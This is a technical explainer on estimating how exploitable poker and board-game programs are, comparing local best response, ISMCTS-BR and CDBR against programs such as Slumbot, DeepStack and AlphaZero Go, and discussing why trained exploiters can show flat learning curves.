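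The ranking of the programs is much less secure. Slumbot finished ahead of Act1 in the competition, but Act1's highest LBR figure is lower. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes Act1 as 1,300 mbb/h less exploitable than Slumbot as measured by LBR, but the gap between their highest figures is only 718 mbb/h. With 56 bets from round 1, Act1 loses three times as much as Slumbot. The LBR figures are all lower bounds, so a true best response might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

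### Why more options can give a lower figure

A true best response never does worse when it has more options, because it can ignore the extra ones, but LBR often does. Slumbot lost 4,020 mbb/h to LBR when LBR could make only pot-sized and all-in bets, but 3,763 when it had a choice of 56 bets. Delaying LBR's bets made a much bigger difference. With 56 bets, LBR won about eight times as much from either version of Hyperborean when it had to check or call until round 3.

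The player who always calls shows why. Its true exploitability is about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR won only 34 when it could make pot-sized and all-in bets from the start, but 49 when it had to wait until round 3, and the full 50 on average when it had to wait until the last round. Against a player who never folds, LBR bets its whole stack as soon as its chance of winning is above one half. The next public cards sometimes turn that hand into an underdog, but LBR has already committed its chips.

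Suppose LBR's first two cards give it a 55% chance of winning, and the public cards will raise this to 90% half the time and lower it to 20% otherwise. Betting 200 big blinds immediately gains 200 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 20 on average. Waiting for all the cards and betting only at 90% gains 0.5 × 200 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 80, minus a fraction of a big blind for the small pots lost. LBR never considers the second plan because it assumes that nobody will bet after a check. It therefore counts only the small pot already on the table when it values a check, and values the all-in bet far more highly.

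A large early bet may also make the victim fold before it has put much money in the pot. In their discussion of LBR, Moravčík and colleagues add that checking in the early rounds lets the pot grow, which makes the victim's later mistakes more expensive. Giving LBR an extra bet size can therefore reduce its winnings when the bet scores well under LBR's formula but gives up a larger profit later in the hand.

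LBR also underestimates exploitability when it has too few actions. Moravčík and colleagues ran LBR against a player who folds to every bet but checks when there is no bet to face. When LBR could only fold or call, it won 250 mbb/h, a third of the true exploitability of 750 mbb/h. It won the small blind when the player folded at the start, but in the other seat it could not bet to make the player fold.

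Forcing LBR to wait is a crude remedy, since the best round to start in depends on the victim. Lisý and Bowling note that LBR could look further ahead, but this would take much more computation. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a deeper search that limits the extra computation. Because the victim's policy is fixed everywhere, a single backward pass over the look-ahead tree finds a best response within it, and the search can start from only the histories consistent with what the exploiter has observed. Researchers can also train an exploiter by reinforcement learning. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a benchmark for poker programs, uses this method alongside LBR.

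### Grouped cards or rounded bets

The four competition programs played using a simplified version of poker, called an abstraction, that grouped similar hands and included only a few bet sizes. When an opponent bets an amount outside the abstraction, the program has to translate it into one of the included sizes. LBR can help separate the effects of these simplifications. If LBR bets only in sizes from the program's abstraction, no translation is needed, so the program's losses must come from grouping hands or from solving the abstraction inaccurately. Lisý and Bowling say that recent programs had generally solved their abstractions well, so the grouping of hands is the likely source of these losses.

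On this test, most of the losses came from card grouping. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/h when LBR used only Hyperborean's own bet sizes, and adding unfamiliar sizes did not increase the loss. For the 2013 version, adding them raised the loss only from 4,743 to 5,062. The researchers did not know the exact bet sizes Slumbot and Act1 used, but such programs almost always include pot-sized and all-in bets. Using only those two sizes, LBR won 4,020 from Slumbot and 2,597 from Act1.

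Schmid instead attributes the heavy losses of abstraction-based programs in the same study to translation. The figures for these four programs do not support that explanation, but it fits well for a fifth program that Lisý and Bowling tested, whose strategy did not group cards at all.

### The program with full card information

This program, called "Full Cards", distinguished every possible hand but was limited to four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all in. Moravčík and colleagues report that even with a smaller stack of 100 big blinds, its strategy took about 14 processor-years to compute and almost 2 terabytes to store.

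LBR did badly with the same four actions, losing 536 ± 87 mbb/h when it started choosing in round 3. With only folds and calls, it lost 424 mbb/h when it chose from the start and 819 when it had to wait. Folding every hand would have lost less than 819. This time waiting hurt LBR, because it had to call any bet in the first two rounds, however poor its cards, and a program that evaluates its own cards well can exploit that.

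Allowing only these four actions makes the game small enough to compute a best response exactly. Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, count about $4.4\times10^{13}$ information states in no-limit hold'em with these actions, fewer than in limit hold'em. Lisý and Bowling report that a true best response using the four actions wins 90 mbb/h from the program. LBR fell short of that by 626 mbb/h. Its negative result also gave no useful lower bound, since exploitability is never below 0.

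When LBR could use 56 bet sizes from round 3 on, it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/h. It won 1,607 mbb/h when it used them from round 1. With only five sizes (the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and the all-in bet), it still won 1,849 mbb/h.

Translation can lose money by treating a bet as larger or smaller than it is. Suppose the pot is 10 chips and an opponent bets 5, but the program treats this as a bet of 10. Folding half its hands is a sensible answer to a bet of 10, because a bluffer then risks 10 chips to win 10 and breaks even. If the program also folds half its hands to the bet of 5, a bluff with worthless cards gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 chips on average. If the program instead rounds bets down, it calls large bets too often and pays off strong hands.

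In the 2,403 result, the program used hard translation, which always maps a given bet to the same known size. Soft translation chooses between neighbouring sizes at random, so an opponent cannot be sure which size the program will use. With soft translation, LBR still won 1,981 ± 224. This test used fewer hands because looking up the huge compressed strategy was slow.

In this case the choice of bets mattered far more than the quality of the search. An exact best response limited to four actions found a weakness of 90 mbb/h, while a greedy one-step search with more actions found one of 2,403 mbb/h. The figure of 90 is only a lower bound on the program's exploitability in real no-limit poker, where opponents can bet any amount.

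The result also qualifies Lisý and Bowling's conclusion that grouping cards matters considerably more than restricting bets. Their conclusion holds for their competition programs, but the full-cards program lost thousands of mbb/h through translation alone, even though it had only half the stack to lose.

### DeepStack

Moravčík and colleagues presented DeepStack in 2017. At each decision, it solves a small look-ahead tree from the actual pot and public cards, using neural networks to estimate the values of positions beyond the tree. It does not translate bets. Moravčík and colleagues tested it with four versions of LBR. The table shows LBR's results in mbb/h, with minus signs where LBR lost.

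| LBR's options | Slumbot 2016 | Full-cards program | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call in every round | 522 ± 50 | −424 ± 37 | −428 ± 87 |
| Call in rounds 1–2, then also pot-sized and all-in bets | 4,020 ± 115 | −536 ± 87 | −383 ± 219 |
| Call in rounds 1–2, then 56 bets | 3,763 ± 104 | 2,403 ± 87 | −775 ± 255 |
| 56 bets in round 2 only | 1,227 ± 79 | 1,008 ± 68 | −602 ± 214 |

The version in the last row targets the second betting round, where DeepStack depends most on its neural networks. LBR lost there too, and with 56 bets in rounds 3 and 4 it lost about as much as it would have by folding every hand. The researchers also changed the set of bets that DeepStack considers. Over 10,000 hands per variant, LBR lost between 383 and 479 mbb/h, with margins of error of more than 200, too wide to show which variant was best.

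Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is substantially less exploitable than earlier programs or a more sophisticated look-ahead is needed to find its weaknesses. They say the tests do not prove it flawless, but their summary table of exploitability bounds lists DeepStack at 0, next to thousands for the other programs, with a note that LBR found no positive bound. A reader who overlooks the note could take the 0 as DeepStack's measured exploitability.

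The tests do give some evidence about particular weaknesses. LBR won 2,403 mbb/h from the full-cards program by using unfamiliar bet sizes, but the same method lost 775 mbb/h to DeepStack. DeepStack therefore probably has this flaw to a much smaller degree, if at all, which fits its design. A lack of betting options could explain LBR's loss of 536 mbb/h to the full-cards program, but it cannot explain the losses to DeepStack.

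But they say little about how exploitable DeepStack is overall. The full-cards program beat LBR by 536 mbb/h in a game where a best response would have won 90 from it. If LBR fell equally far short of a best response to DeepStack, its −383 would correspond to a true figure of 243. Nobody knows the actual shortfall, which could be much smaller or much larger. (DeepStack's designers also proved a theoretical bound on exploitability, but the sparse look-ahead trees that they use in actual play void it.)

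DeepStack also beat 33 professional players by an average of 486 mbb/h after an adjustment for luck. Eleven of them completed the full 3,000 hands, and the best of these lost by 70 ± 119 mbb/h. That is far less than LBR lost in any setting, even though LBR had access to DeepStack's action probabilities and the player did not. This suggests that LBR is a weak opponent for a program of this kind, although the player's result may partly reflect selection, since it is the best of eleven.

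### LBR against later programs

*Depth Limited Solving for Imperfect Information Games* introduced Modicum, a program that can run on a laptop and solves parts of the game during play. It beat two versions of LBR. The first could only fold or bet three quarters of the pot with its first action, then only fold or call, and it lost 570 ± 42 mbb/h. The second had to make the same opening bet and call for the rest of round 1. In round 2 it could choose from a series of bets, starting at a third of the pot and doubling in size, most of them new to Modicum. After that it could only fold or call. It lost 1,377 ± 115 mbb/h, nearly twice what it would have lost by folding every hand.

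The bets in round 2 are a reasonable test of whether Modicum plays poorly against unfamiliar bet sizes. The test is less convincing as a search for Modicum's greatest weakness, because neither version of LBR could bet in rounds 3 or 4, where LBR had won the most from earlier programs. Hyperborean 2014, for example, lost 983 mbb/h when LBR could bet only in round 2, but 4,675 mbb/h when LBR could bet in the last two rounds.

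ReBeL, a program that combines reinforcement learning with search, beat LBR by 881 ± 94 mbb/h. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) lists this next to DeepStack's 383 ± 112 against the same version of LBR, which had to call in rounds 1 and 2 and could then make pot-sized or all-in bets. The margins are one standard deviation, about half as wide as those in the DeepStack paper. The difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it doesn't show that ReBeL is less exploitable, because both results give the same lower bound on exploitability, 0. Once LBR is losing, the size of its loss only shows how well a program does against one particular weak opponent. This version of LBR also couldn't use the unfamiliar bet sizes that exposed weaknesses in the full-cards program.

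An experiment by Gruslys and colleagues suggests that beating LBR can be quite easy. They trained a neural network with their algorithm, ARMAC, on no-limit hold'em restricted to folds, calls, pot-sized bets and all-in bets. Before training, the network lost 704 ± 191 chips per hand to LBR with all four actions. After one hour of training, it won 561 ± 163. Against a version of LBR that could only fold or call in the first two rounds and had all four actions afterwards, it went from losing 230 ± 222 to winning 427 ± 140.

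After 18 days of training on one graphics processor, the network beat those two versions by 519 ± 81 and 867 ± 87 chips per hand. But it lost 46 ± 26 chips per hand to a version that could only fold or call in every round. The researchers call this counter-intuitive, since that version of LBR had fewer options. The same effect appeared with the competition programs, where extra bets could make LBR play worse. If the researchers had run only the two versions with more options, they would have found no positive bound.

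Researchers still use LBR. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians*, used it to track a poker network over four days of training. The final network played about level with the latest version of Slumbot, finishing 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/h ahead over 900,000 hands. Its LBR value was −1,622.7 ± 158.9. Under the DeepStack paper's sign convention, this would mean LBR lost to the network and gave no positive lower bound on its exploitability. If the figure is instead the network's own score, like the Slumbot result, then LBR won and the network is exploitable for at least about 1,600 mbb/h.

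## Learning a best response with search and reinforcement learning

LBR depends on choices a researcher makes by hand, such as which bets it can use and when it starts betting. It also assumes that nobody will bet after its next action. Reinforcement learning replaces much of this with trial and error. The researcher freezes the victim's policy and trains a program by having it play against that policy many times. The trained program's average winnings, like LBR's, are a lower bound on exploitability.

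### Training a standard learner against a frozen policy

*OpenHoldem* calls the plainest version of this method DRL-BR, for "deep reinforcement learning based best response". The victim becomes part of the environment, and the exploiter can be any standard learner, such as DQN or PPO. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to predict how much each action will eventually earn, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly. Let $\rho$ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO maximises the average of

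$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" keeps $\rho$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. An action that did well becomes more likely, but the formula gives no extra credit for raising its probability by more than a fifth in one update.

The luck in poker makes this kind of learning difficult. OpenHoldem reports trouble getting standard PPO to converge in no-limit hold'em. When the advantage $A$ is negative and the probability ratio $\rho$ is large, PPO's objective has no lower limit, so a few unlucky hands can change the network drastically. OpenHoldem caps this term and limits the results used to train the network's value predictions to the number of chips the players have put in. It uses these changes to train a poker program through self-play, but an exploiter that learns from equally noisy hands is likely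 to have the same problem.

After training, the exploiter plays a long match against the victim. OpenHoldem's protocol scores the match with AIVAT, which adjusts each result for the luck of the cards and for the random choices of players whose policies are known. The adjustments average zero, so they do not change the expected result, and the lower bound remains valid.

OpenHoldem describes DRL-BR but reports no results from it. The paper does report testing LBR against its own reinforcement learning program, and LBR lost by more than 335 mbb/h over 40,000 hands. LBR therefore gave no positive lower bound on the program's exploitability, and a trained exploiter would have been a natural next test.

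A plain reinforcement learner only needs to play against the victim, so it works even when the victim's action probabilities are unknown. But it doesn't use those probabilities when they are available. In poker, for example, it has to learn from wins and losses what a large bet implies about the victim's cards, even though researchers could calculate this exactly with Bayes' rule.

### How ISMCTS-BR works

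Timbers and colleagues designed ISMCTS-BR (ISMCTS stands for "information set Monte Carlo tree search") to use the victim's policy during both training and play. Like LBR, it calculates exactly what the victim may be holding. It replaces LBR's one-step look-ahead with a deeper search, and LBR's assumption of no further betting with a neural network trained against this particular victim. Most of the training set-up comes from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Timbers and colleagues introduced the method in a 2020 preprint and revised the paper for the 2022 IJCAI conference. The figures below are from the conference version, which takes precedence where the two differ.

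At each decision, the exploiter runs a fixed number of simulations from its current information state. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Choose one complete history $h$ that fits everything the exploiter has seen, using the true probability of each history given the victim's policy. In poker, this means dealing the victim a possible hand.
2. Play forward from $h$. On the victim's turns, draw an action from its fixed policy. On the exploiter's turns, at information state $I$, take the action with the highest value of

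$$Q(I,a)+C\,P(I,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(I)}}{1+N(I,a)}.$$

3. Stop at the end of the game or at the first position that is not yet in the search tree. At the end of the game, use the actual payoff. Otherwise, use the network's prediction.
4. Add any new position to the tree and update the averages along the path.

In the formula, $Q(I,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ so far, $P(I,a)$ is the probability the network gave it in advance, $N$ counts visits, and $C$ is a constant. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling too early on actions that did well at first. After the simulations, the exploiter chooses an action based on how often the search tried each one.

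The search groups its statistics by information state. If the exploiter cannot tell whether the victim holds a king or a jack, simulations of both cases update the same entry. With separate entries, the search could choose a different action in each case, which no legal opponent can do.

The network takes an information state as its input and returns a probability $p(a)$ for each action and a predicted result $\hat v$. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce

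$$(R-\hat v)^2-\sum_a q(a)\log p(a)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $R$ is the actual result of the game and $q(a)$ is the share of simulations in which the search chose action $a$. The first term makes the predictions more accurate, the second teaches the network to imitate the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually chooses better actions than the network would on its own, so imitating it improves the network, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

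The learned predictions can correct LBR's tendency to bet too early. In the earlier example of a hand with a 55% chance of winning, LBR bets at once and gains 20 big blinds, although waiting would gain about 80. ISMCTS-BR trains its network on the final results of whole games, including games in which the exploiter checked first and bet later, so the predicted value of checking can rise towards 80 without any explicit rule for waiting. But with limited training, the exploiter may not try those later bets often enough to learn from them.

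### Why the search needs the true probabilities

The probability of each history in the first step comes from the weight $w(h)$ used in the exact calculation, which multiplies the chance probabilities by the victim's action probabilities:

$$\Pr(h\mid I)=\frac{w(h)}{\sum_{h'\in I}w(h')}.$$

This formula omits the exploiter's own action probabilities because, with perfect recall, they are the same for every history in $I$ and cancel.

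Earlier versions of information set search did not sample from this distribution. Timbers and colleagues note that such searches can beat basic opponents but do not converge to an exact best response. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, if the victim bluffs with only a quarter of its jacks, an exploiter with the queen should fold to a bet, but a search that dealt kings and jacks equally often would call every time. More simulations would not help, because the search would converge to the wrong expected value for calling.

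If a simulation starts by dealing hands in the right proportions and the victim then acts according to its real policy, each hand also appears in the right proportion at later positions in the tree. For example, a hand that the victim usually folds seldom appears after the victim calls.

The drawback is that the program has to list every hidden possibility and keep its probability in memory. This is easy in hold'em, where the victim can have at most 1,225 hands once the exploiter has seen its own cards. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of about $10^{33}$ ways, which is too many to list. In chess and Go there is only one possible history, so the method becomes an ordinary tree search in which one side's moves come from a fixed policy. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a learned model of the opponent's actions could replace the exact list in games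 with too much hidden information, but they don't test this in their paper.

The search also queries the victim's policy on each of the victim's simulated turns. If the victim returns only actions, researchers can query it repeatedly to estimate its action probabilities. These queries can be slow if the victim does its own calculations before it moves, so researchers can train a fast imitation of the victim to use in the search instead. In experiments on Go, Timbers and colleagues used AlphaZero's policy network in place of the full program. A poor imitation makes the exploiter weaker, but the exploiter's winnings against the real victim are still a valid lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

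### Tests against known values

Timbers and colleagues tested how close the method comes to an exact best response by running it against victims whose exploitability is known or easy to bound. Some victims chose legal actions uniformly at random. Others were simple poker players, which the paper calls "chumps": one always folds, one always calls, one always raises, and one calls or raises with equal probability.

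Such players ignore the state of the game, so the researchers also used rough equilibrium policies. To produce these, they ran CFR+, the algorithm behind Cepheus, for only ten iterations so that the policies would remain exploitable. They ran this test on Goofspiel, in which players bid cards to win point cards, and on small versions of Scotland Yard, in which pursuers chase a fugitive around a map.

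The table shows how much of the exact value ISMCTS-BR found.

| Game | Random play | CFR+, 10 iterations | Always call | Call or raise | Always raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | – | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 99.9% | – | – | – |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 95.7% | – | – | – |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 99.5% | – | – | – |
| Scotland Yard, four small maps | 96–99% | 94.9–99.9% | – | – | – |
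| Limit hold'em | 90% | – | 97% | 94% | 89% |
| No-limit hold'em, four actions | – | – | 99% | at least 95% | at least 77% |

Against the player who always folds, it found 100% in all three forms of poker. Against random play, it found 100% in Connect Four and Go, 99% in the full version of Scotland Yard and 90% in chess. Nobody can compute the exact value for Go, the full version of Scotland Yard or chess, so the researchers assumed that a best response beats a random player every time. That is surely close to the truth in chess, where any competent player almost always beats random moves, so most of the missing 10% must be due to the exploiter's shortcomings.

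The 77% for always raising in no-limit hold'em is a minimum, although it looks like the worst result. This player's true exploitability is unknown, so Timbers and colleagues divided the exploiter's winnings by an upper bound of 50 big blinds per hand, the approximate exploitability of a player who always calls. A best response to the caller can see all the public cards cheaply before it bets. Against constant raises, it has to pay much more to see them, so the true exploitability is probably below 50 big blinds per hand and the exploiter's share of it above 77%.

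The 89% for always raising in limit hold'em is more informative because this player's exact exploitability is known to be 3,698 mbb/h. The missing 11% is about 400 mbb/h, eight times what a strong professional hopes to win. Against a very weak player, a small percentage shortfall can therefore be large by poker standards.

A high percentage can also be easier to achieve than it seems. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) calculated the most that an equilibrium policy can win against a random player. In four-card Goofspiel, the best equilibrium policy won 77.1% of what a best response would, although an equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit any particular opponent. ISMCTS-BR's 97% is only about 20 percentage points higher. In Leduc poker, the best equilibrium policy won only 32.6%, so ISMCTS-BR's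 98% there is stronger evidence that it learned to exploit the victim.

These tests did not include a sophisticated policy in a large game, the case that matters most in practice. The rough equilibria were all in small games, and the hold'em policies were all crude. Dozens of real limit hold'em programs, for which Johanson and colleagues had already published exact values, would have made a harder test, but the conference paper reports no results against them. Timbers and colleagues report that the estimates stayed close to the exact values when CFR+ ran for more than ten iterations, but as a policy nears equilibrium and its exploitability approaches zero, a small absolute error becomes a large percentage error.

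### Where it beats LBR and where it does not

Timbers and colleagues ran their own implementation of LBR in limit hold'em for comparison. The values below are NashConv (twice the exploitability) in mbb/h.

| Victim | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,270 | 2,310 | 2,330 |
| Random play | 7,960 | 5,690 | 8,800 |

Against random play, ISMCTS-BR found 90% of the exact value and LBR found 65%. A random player makes mistakes throughout the hand, and LBR ignores what it could win from the later ones.

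LBR did slightly better against the player who always calls. This player never bets or folds, so LBR's assumption about its future behaviour is exactly right. The 40 mbb/h gap may also be partly noise, since the standard errors of the LBR figures were as high as 30.

LBR's assumption about its own later bets is wrong, even against this player. The error matters little in limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, but in no-limit LBR came close to winning the full 50 big blinds per hand only when the researchers made it wait. ISMCTS-BR won 49.7 without being told to wait, roughly matching the best hand-tuned version of LBR.

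The difference was larger against the player who calls or raises at random. ISMCTS-BR won 47.9 big blinds per hand, while the best LBR result that Lisý and Bowling had reported was 24.4. LBR therefore missed about half of this player's exploitability, even after some tuning by people who knew poker well.

ISMCTS-BR takes far more computation than LBR. Each experiment used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips. It must also train a new exploiter for every victim, while LBR needs no training and runs on ordinary processors. But ISMCTS-BR does not need a rule of thumb for valuing unfinished games. Assuming that everyone checks works tolerably in poker, but that rule has no obvious equivalent in Scotland Yard or Go.

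### The Slumbot result

The hardest poker test was against Slumbot, one of the competition programs that LBR had exploited. ISMCTS-BR could fold, call, bet the size of the pot or go all in on every round, and it won 1,259 mbb/h. Slumbot would have lost only 750 mbb/h by folding every hand, so ISMCTS-BR clearly found serious weaknesses, and it did so without poker-specific knowledge.

LBR had won about three times as much from Slumbot 2016 as ISMCTS-BR did. ISMCTS-BR won more than the versions of LBR that could act freely from the first round, which won 522 with folds and calls and 763 with 56 bet sizes. LBR won 4,020 when it had to check or call until round 3 and could then use the same four actions as ISMCTS-BR. Timbers and colleagues attribute the difference to hand-tuning that relies on knowledge of poker.

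This comparison would count against ISMCTS-BR if both methods had played the same program. Calling for two rounds and then following LBR is a legal policy with the four actions ISMCTS-BR had, so against the same program a fully trained exploiter should have won at least 4,020, more than three times ISMCTS-BR's 1,259.

However, the two methods played against different versions of Slumbot 2016. Timbers and colleagues tested a reproduction. Slumbot's author, Eric Jackson, supplied the 2016 data files, which ran with newer code and a configuration he believed was the closest match. Milec and colleagues later obtained the reproduction's strategy, and Jackson confirmed that it differed from the one in the original LBR study. When Milec and colleagues reran LBR on this strategy, waiting until round 3 no longer helped.

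| Slumbot version | Method | Winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2016 | LBR, four actions from round 3 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| Original 2016 | LBR, 56 bets from round 1 | 763 ± 84 |
| Reproduction | ISMCTS-BR, four actions | 1,259 |
| Reproduction | LBR, four actions from round 1 | 1,388 ± 150 |
| Reproduction | CDBR, four actions | 1,774 ± 137 |

The 4,020 is therefore not a lower bound for the reproduction, and much of the apparent threefold gap probably comes from a difference between the programs. But LBR, a one-step search, won 1,388 from the same reproduction, so the learned method, ISMCTS-BR, did no better and may have done slightly worse. Timbers and colleagues gave no margin of error for their figure, so we can't tell which method did better.

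The highest result came from CDBR, or continual depth-limited best response, which Milec and colleagues developed. It searches a few actions ahead with the victim's policy fixed, then values the positions it reaches as if both players would play perfectly from there on. It repeats this as the hand progresses. The assumption of perfect play is too pessimistic about a weak victim, but it provides a guarantee that LBR lacks. With exact position values, CDBR never wins less on average than the value of the game. In Leduc poker, LBR failed to make any profit from a policy produced by 34 iterations of CFR, while CDBR cannot fall below zero gain in this way. (In no-limit hold'em the position values are approximate, which weakens the guarantee.)

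CDBR can also miss large weaknesses. A deeper search sometimes did worse than a shallower one because it exploited an early mistake and so never reached a part of the game where the victim would have made a bigger one. In small games, CDBR and ISMCTS-BR had similar results against random play. In Goofspiel, CDBR won as much as a best response would when it looked three turns ahead, while ISMCTS-BR won 95–97% of that amount. In Leduc, CDBR won 97.1% and ISMCTS-BR won 98%. CDBR needs only one set of position values per game, which it can use against any victim without further training.

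CDBR used the same four actions as ISMCTS-BR, so a best response restricted to those actions would win at least as much as CDBR did. ISMCTS-BR therefore won at most about 71% of what that best response would win, or 77% if CDBR's true average is at the bottom of its confidence interval. Milec and colleagues consider the difference between the two methods' results statistically significant, provided that Timbers and colleagues played more than 50,000 hands. Since both methods could make the same bets, the shortfall must come from incomplete training or from the limits of the network and search.

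ISMCTS-BR usually found 95% or more of the exact value in its validation tests, but it found a smaller share against a competition program in a much larger game. The real shortfall may be even greater, because all three methods used only four actions against the reproduction. LBR with 56 bet sizes won far more from the full-cards program than an exact best response could win with four actions, so an exploiter with more bet sizes might also win much more than 1,774 from Slumbot.

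## How the estimate depends on compute and training design

How much a trained exploiter wins depends on both the victim's weaknesses and how well the exploiter's training went. ISMCTS-BR fell short against the Slumbot reproduction, but this became clear only when another method won more. An exploiter whose results improve and then level off may have reached a best response, or it may have stopped learning. In one set of Go experiments, a change in the training raised the exploiter's win rate from 40% or less to about 90%.

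### What a learned estimate costs

For each experiment in the 2022 conference paper, Timbers and colleagues used about 128 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play games and four more to update the exploiter's network. Training took 100,000 learning steps of 2,048 positions each, or about 205 million in total. They usually reported an average over the last 2,500 steps.

Timbers and colleagues trained the two victim Go programs with 4,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for learning, much more hardware than they used for the exploiters. The comparison is rough, because the exploiters played on newer chips and AlphaZero's standard training lasts 800,000 steps. But an exploiter has an easier task, since it only has to beat one fixed opponent. Adversaries have also beaten KataGo, a leading Go program, after training with far less computation than KataGo did.

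In small games, learning a best response wastes effort because exact calculation is much faster. The 2020 preprint of *Approximate Exploitability* reports that ISMCTS-BR takes 150 seconds in Leduc poker, while exact calculation takes 30 microseconds, making it five million times faster. Learning runs in such games are useful for checking the method, but not for measuring the victim's exploitability. Exact calculation is also the better choice in limit hold'em if the victim's strategy is stored as a table, since it takes 76 processor-days and doesn't underestimate exploitability.

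Learning a best response becomes worthwhile when the game is too large to traverse, or when the victim moves too slowly for anyone to list its whole policy. Even then, it makes sense to first try searches that need less compute, such as LBR, where they exist.

### Chess and the missing reward signal

The 2020 preprint also describes exploiters trained against AlphaZero chess networks from different stages of training. The researchers found an exploiter for the network saved after 50,000 steps, but not for those saved at 100,000 steps or later. They attributed the failures to a lack of reward signal.

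ISMCTS-BR learns from the results of whole games. If the exploiter loses every game, every position it visits gets the same training target, −1, and the network learns to predict a loss everywhere. When every move has the same value, the search formula spreads visits roughly in proportion to the probabilities the network already gives the moves. The network is trained to imitate those visits, so it mostly relearns the probabilities it already had. Any push towards better play then has to come from the random noise that AlphaZero-style training adds to encourage exploration.

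The later chess networks may have had fewer weaknesses, or weaknesses that were harder to reach. But an exploiter trained from scratch could also fail against a victim with many losing lines if it never played well enough to reach one. An exploiter that already beat the 50,000-step network would have been a natural starting point for attacking the next one. The conference paper used a similar idea in Go.

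### Go, before and after a curriculum

The two Go victims differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One, AlphaZero MSE, learned to predict the final result, as in the original AlphaZero. The other, AlphaZero TD25, learned from its own evaluations 25 steps later. Both ran 800 search simulations before each move. The exploiter's search modeled the victim as following its policy network alone.

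By the end of training, the exploiters won roughly 20% of games against MSE and 40% against TD25. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, although it is the weaker program in direct matches, winning only 23.25% of games against TD25. These figures do not support that conclusion. If a win counts 1 and a loss −1, an opponent with win rate $w$ earns

$$w-(1-w)=2w-1$$

per game. If it plays both colours equally often, the value of the game cancels, and $2w-1$ is a lower bound on exploitability. It is positive only if the opponent wins more than half its games.

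| Victim | Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero MSE | Exploiter, single run | about 20% | −0.6 |
| AlphaZero MSE | AlphaZero TD25 | 76.75% | 0.535 |
| AlphaZero TD25 | Exploiter, single run | about 40% | −0.2 |
| AlphaZero TD25 | AlphaZero MSE | 23.25% | −0.535 |

Neither exploiter gave a positive lower bound on exploitability. But any legal opponent can provide one, and TD25 did much better against MSE than the exploiter trained to beat MSE. On this evidence, MSE is exploitable by at least 0.535 out of a maximum of 1, and there is no positive lower bound for TD25.

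The researchers then trained exploiters with a curriculum of increasingly difficult opponents. The exploiter first played against an AlphaZero victim that ran one simulation per move, then continued training against victims with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. With one simulation, the victim mostly follows its policy network, so the exploiter's assumption about its opponent is nearly right and early wins are easier to get. The victim gets somewhat stronger at each later stage, but by then the exploiter has already learned some ways to win.

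At the end of the curriculum, the exploiter won around 90% of its games, a payoff of about 0.8. The seven stages may have involved more training in total, so the order of the opponents may not explain the whole improvement. Either way, the earlier win rates had levelled off at 20% and 40% because of limits in the training, and the victims were more exploitable than those rates suggested.

It is unclear how the exploiter won. A commenter on the LessWrong post *even superhuman go ais have surprising failure modes* points out that the paper discusses Go only briefly and does not describe the exploit. The exploiter may have taken advantage of end-of-game scoring. Computer Go rules commonly count every stone left on the board, including stones that human players would agree are dead. A program that passes before capturing them can lose a game that people would score as a win. One adversary trained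 against KataGo won this way. If the AlphaZero exploiter did too, its 90% result is still a valid lower bound under the rules in use, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw in the victim's ordinary play.

### Why a flat curve can hide a winning line

The combination lock is a standard example in reinforcement learning theory of training that makes no progress for a long time. It goes back to Koenig and Simmons (1993). The learner makes $H$ decisions in a row, each with one right option, and gets a reward only if all of them are right. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version with two options per decision. A learner that chooses at random there wins a game with probability $2^{-H}$, so it needs on the order of $2^H$ games to learn anything useful.

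Suppose a victim loses only if the exploiter finds 20 right moves in a row, with two plausible moves each time. A best response wins every game. Random play wins one game in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. The chance that 100,000 training games include no win at all is

$$\left(1-2^{-20}\right)^{100{,}000}\approx0.91.$$

So 91% of such training runs would produce a completely flat curve, even though the victim is as exploitable as possible. Doubling the run length only reduces this to 83%.

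Learning from earlier games does not help until the first win. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) gives the example of Q-learning, the method behind DQN, with all value estimates starting at zero. Each unsuccessful game returns a reward of zero, which matches the estimates, so the algorithm leaves them unchanged and is still choosing at random when the next game starts.

A curve can also level off above zero. Suppose the same victim has a second weakness that takes one obvious move to exploit and wins the exploiter 0.2 per game. The exploiter soon finds it, and its winnings rise to 0.2 and stay there, so training appears to have converged. The other line of play would win 1 per game, but the exploiter now gives up a reliable 0.2 whenever it explores, and most of its games no longer reach the decisions it would need to learn.

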